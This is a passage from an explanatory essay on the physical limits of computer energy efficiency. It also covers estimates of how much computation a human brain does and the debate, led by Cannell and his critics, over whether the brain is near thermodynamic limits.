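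Rubin is far from that ratio. At full speed it does about 800 four-bit operations for each 4-bit number its memory can deliver. If neither Rubin's ratio nor the energy its memory uses per bit improved, a chip that kept its memory fully busy could not exceed about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/J, only twice Rubin's present efficiency, even if its arithmetic used no energy.

Software can raise the ratio in some kinds of work. Multiplying larger matrices increases the number of operations faster than the amount of data, so the chip can reuse each piece of data more. Training benefits from this, as does serving many users at once, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to all their requests. A chip generating text for a single user gets little reuse, since for each token it fetches every weight to do just one multiplication and one addition. The 200-fold figure is therefore best understood as a limit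 on arithmetic. Whole AI computers will fall short of it unless memory improves almost as much.

Current estimates of CMOS limits may be too pessimistic, as some past forecasts were. In the early 2000s the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. FinFETs prevented that, and a 2014 study of one processor found that leakage caused less than 2 per cent of its energy use. In 2005 Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could reach at most about 10^10 FLOP/J for 64-bit numbers. NVIDIA's 2024 B200 chip achieves about 3 × 10^10. This doesn't refute Frank, who was writing about transistors that manufacturers have since replaced, but it shows that a limit tied to current technology can go out of date within two decades.

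Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The energy efficiency of computers doubled every year and a half from 1946 to 2000, but the doubling time then lengthened to 2.7 years, so extending the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated later gains. The forecast that wire capacitance would stay flat has held so far. Ho and colleagues allowed for better transistors and lower voltages than the industry's current roadmap does, so a surprise like FinFETs is less likely to upset their estimate. An unexpected advance outside ordinary CMOS still could.

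### Ways past the limit

The estimate covers digital chips that store bits as charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic and lose the energy used in each switch. It leaves out reversible computing, discussed in the previous section, and several technologies that still erase bits but waste less energy doing so. Some of these technologies have produced laboratory results.

Every chip in the table above uses high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips right beside the processor. This shortens the wires and cuts the energy per access to about a quarter of that of ordinary memory modules, a gain already included in present efficiency. Putting the memory directly on top of the processor would shorten the wires further, but the processor's heat would then have to escape through the memory, and a fault in any layer could ruin the whole stack.

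A more thorough solution is to keep all the data on the processor itself. Modha and colleagues (2023), in *Science*, tested NorthPole, an IBM chip that places memory next to each of its arithmetic units and uses no external memory while it runs. On an image-recognition task, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a comparable manufacturing process. NorthPole is an ordinary digital chip and stays within the CMOS limit, so its result shows how much energy existing designs lose by moving data. But it holds only 224 megabytes, so a language model with 10^11 parameters stored at 4 bits each would need more than 200 such chips.

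Computing in memory goes further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory cells. Each cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance, so the chip never has to fetch it. The chip applies the input as a voltage, the resulting current is the product of voltage and conductance, and currents from many cells add up along a shared wire. Le Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Electronics*, measured 9.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule on such a chip. That equals Rubin's efficiency on paper, even though IBM made the chip with a much older manufacturing process. But the chip holds only about four million weights, analogue currents are noisy, and converting them back into digital numbers uses energy. The result makes a large gain plausible for running trained models, but less so for training, which has to change the weights constantly and precisely.

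Optical links can reduce the energy needed to move data between chips. Light in a fibre or waveguide loses little energy over distance, and there is no long wire to charge. Daudlin and colleagues (2025, *Nature Photonics*) built a link whose transmitting and receiving circuits together used 120 fJ per bit, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 fJ for the electrical connections in the energy table. A complete link would use more, because it also needs a laser and circuits to prepare the data. Optical links would help most in large clusters, but they can't reduce the energy used by arithmetic or memory cells.

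Superconducting logic replaces transistors with junctions that need very little energy to switch, and connects them with wires that have no resistance. In *MANA* (2021), Ayala and colleagues described a working microprocessor whose junctions use about 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per switch at 4 kelvin. If a real refrigerator needs 400 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, the total is about 6 × 10^-19 joules per switch. That is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure Ho and colleagues give for a CMOS gate today, but within the range they think CMOS could eventually reach. The processor had about 20,000 junctions, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100, and nobody has built a superconducting memory large enough for an AI model.

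Of these, computing in memory and optical links seem most likely to matter within the next decade, because they can be combined with existing chips and address the largest losses. None of the measurements comes from a machine that could train or run a leading AI model.

### What the headroom is worth in money

Energy is a small part of the price of computing. In their 2023 example, Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. At those prices, with chips running at full speed, the 10^25 FLOP that Cannell attributes to GPT-4's training would use about $1.9 million of chip life and $200,000 of electricity. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would cut the electricity bill to $1,000, but the total would fall by less than a tenth if chips still cost as much per operation. For the total to fall to about $10,000, each dollar of hardware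 would also have to do 200 times as much work.

Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, after adjusting for precision. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take 13 years. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, largely because Google pays little more than the cost of production, while NVIDIA's customers also pay its profit margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper by shrinking that margin, even if chips became no more efficient.

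Efficiency matters more where electricity is scarce than where it is expensive. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips and do 1.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. Running at full speed for a year, it would do 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 500 times GPT-4's training compute. At the estimated CMOS limit, the same 100 megawatts would provide about 9 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. Ho and colleagues calculate that all the energy humanity used in 2021 would be enough for about 10^35 FLOP.

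## How much computation does a human brain do?

Estimates of how much computation a capability needs usually start with the human brain, because human brains already do research, run economies and fight wars, each using about 20 watts.

The most thorough estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked what computing speed would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. After consulting more than 30 experts and trying four methods, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk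 to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Counting spikes

The method to which Carlsmith gives most weight adds up the work that the brain's parts do. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along branching fibres to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of the effect is the synapse's weight, which changes as the brain learns. A computer can imitate the event by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. The estimate is then

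FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

| Factor | Low | High | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10-fold |
| Average spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10-fold |
| FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100-fold |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** | **10,000-fold** |

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, which multiply to about 10^15 FLOP/s.

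The number of FLOP per spike contributes as much to the spread as the other two factors combined, and nobody can measure it directly. The figure of 100 allows for processes that a single addition leaves out. For example, one published estimate includes 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning.

The firing rate used to cause more disagreement. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some early estimates took that as the average. In 1998 Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. But spikes use energy, which limits how often neurons can fire on average. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The same study estimated the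 average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second.

### What happens inside a neuron

The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, even when no spike has arrived. With 1,000 updates a second and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Switching from spikes to time steps therefore raises the estimate by at least a thousandfold, more than any factor in the table. Carlsmith counts spikes because he sees no need to compute anything at an idle synapse whose weight isn't changing.

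Time steps are harder to avoid for neurons than for synapses, because a neuron may fire at any moment. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer that updates each neuron 1,000 times a second loses most of that advantage. The total computation then depends on how detailed the model of each neuron must be.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
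|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13,000 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a highly detailed cell model | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

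Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, and thinks many computational neuroscientists would agree. The last row is the best evidence for a much higher figure. It comes from a 2020 experiment in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers, but a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors. The complexity therefore came mainly from how these receptors respond to signals on the dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its input.

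If every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total would exceed the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is very probably enough. He gives the result limited weight. The experimenters expected that a smaller network might do, and they demanded very precise predictions, which the brain's work may not require. A system can also take more computation to predict than it usefully performs. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to forecast but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could learn it.

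The shape of a dendrite is a reason to expect a lower compute requirement. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Branches can't outnumber inputs, so under these assumptions dendrites could multiply the computation by 11 at most. But this calculation assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive, but has to update hundreds of branches continuously, dendrites could multiply the computation by a hundred or more.

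The estimate could also be too high. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, perhaps because the brain uses many unreliable cells to represent one quantity. If so, a computer could track the quantity and ignore the individual cells. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, and says he would look into this argument first if he had more time.

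### Three other methods

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose work a program can already do, and scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so by this estimate it does 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its signals need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

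Carlsmith applied the same method to the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier of the time used 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the task would occupy 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the share of the visual cortex has a clear meaning, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

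A third method uses the Landauer limit. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. If each FLOP erases 8 bits, a computer operating at this limit could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. This is not a strict upper bound on the computation the brain's work requires, because reversible computing needs few erasures however many steps a task takes. Still, several physicists and neuroscientists told Carlsmith that the brain's useful computing must be far below this level.

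The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a shorter account of the research, gives two examples. Christiano judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of an NVIDIA V100, a chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as one step along a link in a network. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP per step, which implies 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

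| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modelling the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, from edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts, 8-bit operations | At most about 10^21 |
| Communication capacity | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Most of these ranges include 10^15 FLOP/s or come close to it, but they are too wide to confirm it strongly. The figure is still useful as a unit, the brain-equivalent, which is about the speed of one H100, but this unit is only a convention. Carlsmith argues that asking for the one number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain is like asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge.

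### Copying a brain and doing its work

Much larger figures for the brain usually refer to something different, the computing needed to imitate its biology. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated this in 2008 for several levels of detail, and Carlsmith reports their results. A model that tracks the average activity of groups of neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s. One that simulates each neuron's spikes needs 10^18, and one that includes the chemical reactions of the cell's metabolism needs 10^25. Following the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43.

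Carlsmith thinks these figures are very rough. The figure for spikes doesn't match its own inputs, since 10^15 synapses at 10 FLOP each per time step, with 1,000 time steps a second, make 10^19 FLOP per second. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the participants, who were not a neutral sample, mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spikes and metabolism.

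Whether physical limits matter depends on the level chosen. If a brain requires 10^18 FLOP/s, NVIDIA's planned 100-megawatt site, which would provide 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, could run 160 copies. At 10^25 FLOP/s, a single copy would need more than 60,000 such sites, which together would use about a third as much power as humanity does now. At 10^43 FLOP/s, even chips operating at the Landauer limit, as Forethought calculates it, would need around two million times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

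Ordinary computers show why imitating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the same work. A V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An engineer who didn't understand the chip might budget one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Enthusiasts who simulated every transistor of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, ran it at a thousandth of its original speed on a computer with a thousand times its clock rate.

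*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) makes a similar point about a games console in an example added in December 2025. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced its behaviour perfectly needed a 3-gigahertz PC to match the console's speed. Less faithful programs had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with occasional errors and some patches for particular games.

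One weakness of the comparison is that neuroscientists don't know which details they can leave out for most of the brain, whereas engineers know this for a V100 or a games console because they know what those machines are for. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power was not the main obstacle.

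### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and takes the low end of each range: 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s. He would then divide by a large factor, because programmers who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip without imitating neurons. He suggests perhaps 100 but admits he can't justify that number. By this reasoning, 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. An NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale in 2023, does 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

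He gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with this card could run, at human speed, an AI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or better. In both cases he assumes that people already know how to build the AI and have spent about three years making it more efficient, so neither figure includes the chance that nobody finds the method.

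The program also has to fit in memory. Byrnes guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a large language model has. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. These figures imply about 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion bits, for all of it. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would store about the same amount. The card can read 10^12 bytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

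In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. This weakens his conclusion more than he acknowledges, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Even a card that could hold 100 gigabytes could read all of it only ten times a second at the same bandwidth. Byrnes did not change his probabilities. He argues that a program would seldom need to read all its memories, since most are inactive at any moment, and he expects future researchers to work around any bottleneck.

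In the comments on the post, Cannell accepts about 10^14 synaptic events per second but points out that they are sparse, meaning that at any moment most connections are absent or idle. A graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only on dense arithmetic. He estimates that filling the gaps in the cortex's wiring with zeros would take 10^15 connections updated 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. That is over a thousand times Byrnes's figure for the card's speed.

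Cannell's other objection is that running a single mind takes too much memory bandwidth. Like a chip generating text for a single user, the chip has to read about one byte for every FLOP. At 10^14 FLOP/s, that means 10^14 bytes per second, a hundred times what an RTX 4090 can deliver. Cannell argues that compressing the brain's knowledge would not help, because compact storage takes more computation to use. The brain spreads its knowledge over many synapses so that each thought involves only a few of them.

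Byrnes answered by comparing the brain with GPT-3. If language occupies a tenth of a 10^14 FLOP/s brain and a thought lasts 0.3 seconds, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that GPT-3 does something comparable with a tenth of that, although it uses its stored knowledge in compact form. Cannell replied that the two amounts of computation are about equal given the uncertainties, and that the brain learned its language from far less text. Another commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed what he needed to prove, that a 2022 language model already had everything human-level language requires.

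Cannell's objections are strong against the claim that a single card could run a single mind. They matter less to a company with a data centre, because many copies can share what a chip fetches if they need the same weights at the same time. Even without sharing, a hundred cards per mind is few for a company that owns tens of thousands. So the dispute is mostly about whether individuals could run such a system at home, which matters a great deal for any attempt to control it.

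### Why the brain sets no minimum

A working brain can show that some amount of computation is enough, but not that a machine needs that much. In Carlsmith's analogy, if the only known bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, we know that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design could use 20,000. Engineers don't face the same constraints that shaped the brain's evolution. It had to be made of slow, noisy cells, fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and it could never be redesigned from scratch. Christiano nevertheless expects the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks.

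Byrnes quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that a chess program can beat any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes roughly estimates that such a program has under 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a system as intelligent as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both. But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and he agreed that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does.

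Yudkowsky has suggested the lowest hardware requirements for general intelligence. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got it to run on a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take a hundred or a thousand years. He added that a superintelligence could probably get it to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes found no written argument for either claim. He doubts the second because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a mind must know about the world, and the chip is too slow to work out the rest as needed. Another critic noted that a 286 couldn't even process live video.

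The brain is also evidence only about the computation needed to run a finished system. An adult brain is the product of evolution and decades of learning, and a chip that matched its speed would still need the right algorithm and training.

Despite the uncertainty, these estimates are useful for judging how many human-level minds a data center could run. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site could run 160,000 if each needed one brain-equivalent (10^15 FLOP/s), or 1,600 if each needed Cannell's 10^17 FLOP/s. If each needed 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely, running one would take six such sites, and whether AI could replace human workers in large numbers would depend on how much ordinary chips can still improve.

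## Does the brain's low energy use show that limits are far away or close?

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do its work, its efficiency is equivalent to 10^15 / 20 = 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. NVIDIA's Rubin chip reaches 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, so on this estimate the brain is about five times as efficient as a leading AI chip of 2026. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing, so the table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range, using 8-bit figures throughout.

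| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain's FLOP/J | Compared with Rubin | Compared with the estimated CMOS limit | Compared with Forethought's Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 19 times worse | 2,400 times worse | 60 million times worse |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 times better | 24 times worse | 600,000 times worse |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 500 times better | 4 times better | 6,000 times worse |

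If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s, chips overtook its efficiency years ago, but if it performs 10^17, it is already more efficient than anything engineers are likely to make from ordinary transistors. Only the comparison with the Landauer bound leads to the same conclusion for every estimate in the table, which is that the brain uses at least thousands of times more energy than the bound requires.

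People have drawn opposite conclusions from the brain's 20-watt power use. Some conclude that general intelligence needs very little energy. In its first 30 years, which include childhood and education, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, or about $530 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. On this view, a machine that needs a power station to do the same work must be wasting nearly all of its energy, so there should be plenty of room to improve.

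The other conclusion is that evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits of efficiency. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, and nearer 50 per cent in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An animal with a brain that uses less energy needs less food, so natural selection has favoured efficient brains for hundreds of millions of years. If the brain is close to the physical limits, machines that match it will have little room to improve beyond human level. Cannell argues for this view in *Brain Efficiency*.

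### Cannell's argument

Cannell starts from the energy barrier that keeps heat from flipping a bit. Brains and ordinary chips lose that much energy each time they switch. He puts it at around 1 electronvolt (eV) for a very reliable switch and 0.1 eV for a noisy one. One eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 56 times the Landauer minimum at room temperature.

Cannell models a synapse as multiplying an incoming signal by its weight, with the number of ions that flow representing the result. This analogue arithmetic takes a lot of energy because ions arrive at random. A count of N ions fluctuates by about √N, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes roughly 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell uses 100,000 to allow for some unreliability. At 0.1 eV each, one multiplication takes 10^4 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications per second, the brain's synapses need on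 the order of 0.1 to 1 watt. He notes that about 100,000 ions also cross the receiving cell's membrane when a real synapse fires.

Wiring is the other large use of energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across each tile takes as much energy as one switching operation. This gives about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre for reliable signals and 10 fJ for noisy ones, which is what engineers measure in real chips. He estimates that a nerve fibre carries 10 bits per second on average. His figures imply about a million kilometres of nerve fibre, which would use about 1 watt.

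The two minimums add up to one or two watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts, not 20, and concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a device of its size. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but also less surface from which to lose heat. He calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power and losing heat only by radiation, would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

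Cannell estimated that graphics chips of 2021, like the brain, were within one or two orders of magnitude of their limits. If so, AI that matches the brain will arrive when conventional hardware has almost stopped improving. An AI could then gain little by redesigning its own hardware, and a sudden jump far past human ability would be unlikely.

### Which steps survive

Few people criticized the argument in detail until 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Critics then disputed every step of the argument.

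In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) pointed out that a device needs a high energy barrier to be reliable but doesn't have to lose that energy. The device could recover most of the energy when it erases a bit and release only the Landauer minimum, however reliable the erasure. Cannell objected that this minimum was an average over many erasures and didn't apply to erasing a single bit reliably at a given moment. DaemonicSigil answered that only the energy was an average, and that every erasure could have an error rate as low as 10^-15.

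Theory supports parts of both positions. In *Refining Landauer’s Stack*, Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020) showed that when the control signals used for erasure look the same played backwards, reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's formula suggests, and the energy grows without limit as errors approach zero. They recommend developing signals that lack this symmetry. Reliability therefore takes extra energy under some simple ways of operating a device, but this isn't a law for all devices.

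Cannell replied to this and several other criticisms that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the barrier energy every time. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". His point about reliability holds with that qualification, but the claim that the brain is near thermodynamic limits is wrong unless it is qualified in the same way.

DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why multiplication has to be analogue. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing them takes about 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit, tens of thousands of times less than Cannell's 10^4 eV. Cannell answered that this ignores the circuit needed to do the multiplication. He estimates that a digital circuit with all the functions of a synapse, including its memory and its ability to learn, would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more. At 1 eV for each transistor, and about ten times that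 for wires, the circuit would use at least as much energy as the synapse. His answer is reasonable for circuits that anyone knows how to build.

Cannell's choice of 8 bits is harder to defend. He bases it partly on artificial neural networks, which need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, but the measurements he cites for synapses in the hippocampus average around 5 bits. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the number of ions a synapse needs, so a 5-bit synapse needs 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but says the precise ones use most of the energy.

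A participant in the prize discussion made a more basic objection, that thinking may not require all those multiplications because many of them may be noise or duplication. Like the hurricane in Carlsmith's example, a synapse may take more computation to describe than it usefully performs. Cannell replied that most software also wastes much of a chip's arithmetic, yet engineers still rate the chip by its FLOP/s. That is a fair way to rate hardware, but it means he has shown at most that synapses perform their own operations efficiently. A different design might think equally well with far fewer operations.

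The wiring step did worst. A physicist writing as spxtr worked out a counterexample, which Gietelink Oldenziel reproduced in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. It uses 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. With 1 watt going in at 5 gigahertz, more than 0.9 watts turn into heat along the way. What arrives is still strong enough to carry up to 160 billion bits per second, according to the standard formula for a noisy channel. The loss is

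0.9 W / (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 mm) ≈ 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre

This is more than 150 times lower than the 10 fJ at the lower end of Cannell's range, and less input power would reduce it further. But the cable is far too thick to connect transistors. Cannell later said he regretted calling his figure fundamental, and described it instead as a trade-off in which thin, densely packed wires lose more energy than thick ones.

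Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, thinks it was a coincidence that the tile model matched real chips so well. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be enough to stand out from the noise in a wire. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both, so their wires lose around 500,000 times more energy than they need to. The capacitance given earlier for chip wires, 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre, supports this explanation. Charging a millimetre of wire to 500 millivolts takes 50 fJ, and a bit differs from the one before it only half the time, so the average is 25 fJ per bit. This result is within Cannell's range, even though the calculation doesn't use the tile model.

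Byrnes lists several ways to close the voltage gap. Engineers could put a tiny voltage converter next to each transistor, or replace transistors with mechanical switches that carry many charges and so respond to a weaker signal. He thinks these ideas are physically sound, and laboratories have demonstrated some of them, but he isn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for them to reach commercial chips.

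The cooling argument has a gap too, because blood cools the brain and air or liquid cools chips, with radiation hardly mattering to either. One commenter on DaemonicSigil's post argued that a brain half as wide would use half the power for its wires and stay at the same temperature, because heat would have half as far to travel to the surface. Cannell doubted this because coolant would have only a quarter of the surface area from which to remove heat. The commenter was not confident about the scaling either, but pointed out that liquid nitrogen would cool a machine far better than blood cools a brain.

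Gietelink Oldenziel split the prize between DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the 200-fold estimate for CMOS. He judged as a layman and rewarded new arguments whether or not they were right, so the prize is weak evidence about who won the debate. However, he said he had gone from very sympathetic to Cannell to "much more skeptical", and that the tile model seemed likely to be invalid.

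Cannell's practical conclusion is better supported than his derivation. Ho and colleagues, who didn't use the tile model, put the CMOS limit at 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per joule, or about 0.8 fJ each. Cannell's minimum for an analogue multiplication is 1.6 fJ. A 20-watt brain that does 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second uses 20 to 200 fJ for each, 12 to 250 times these limits. So if Cannell's count of the brain's operations is about right, the brain is one to two and a half orders of magnitude less efficient than conventional hardware might become, a much smaller gap than six orders of magnitude.

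### What the brain spends its energy on

Neuroscientists have measured the brain's energy use much more directly. Cells power their work with ATP, and each molecule supplies about 10 to 20 k_B T. In the human cortex, pumping back the ions that a single spike moves takes about 2.2 billion ATP molecules, or a few times 10^10 k_B T.

Sending one bit across a synapse takes about 10,000 ATP molecules, according to Simon Laughlin and colleagues, cited in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, puts this energy at about 10^5 k_B T, more than 100,000 times the Landauer minimum. He estimates that a synapse needs about 5 × 10^6 k_B T to acquire one bit through learning. But because the chemistry of learning is slow, it uses only 4 to 11 per cent as much energy as synaptic transmission at low firing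 rates.

The two sides disagree about how much useful work a synapse does, and better energy measurements won't settle that. Cannell's minimum of 10^4 eV for a synaptic multiplication equals about 4 × 10^5 k_B T, four times the energy that carries one bit across a synapse. The two figures are close for estimates this rough. A synapse therefore uses 100,000 times too much energy if it only passes on a bit, but wastes almost none if it does an 8-bit multiplication by the most energy-efficient analogue method.

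For a whole neuron the gap looks larger still. By one comparison, a neuron uses 10^7 times the thermal minimum per bit, or more than 10^9 times with inhibition (the signals that stop neurons from firing) included. But that comparison treats the energy used to carry signals as energy used for computing. According to Karbowski, most of the brain's energy goes on producing spikes, sending them along nerve fibres and passing them across synapses. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, so an ideal machine could in principle avoid much of this energy use, although real machines, like brains, do use energy to move bits.

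Chips are often less energy-efficient than the brain because they have to fetch numbers from memory. Fetching two 32-bit numbers can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to a review that *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, so the brain never has to fetch it. Chips that compute in memory copy this arrangement. Much of the brain's advantage in running a single mind may come from it rather than from especially efficient parts.

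There is good evidence that evolution tuned synapses to save energy. Researchers artificially varied the strength of the current that synapses in the visual pathway let through. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* reports that a stronger current could have carried four times as much information as the natural one. But the synapses transmitted the most bits per joule at the natural strength, according to *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, which reviews the results. This shows that evolution found the best setting for one property of a synapse, but not that a synapse made of proteins and salt water is the best possible device.

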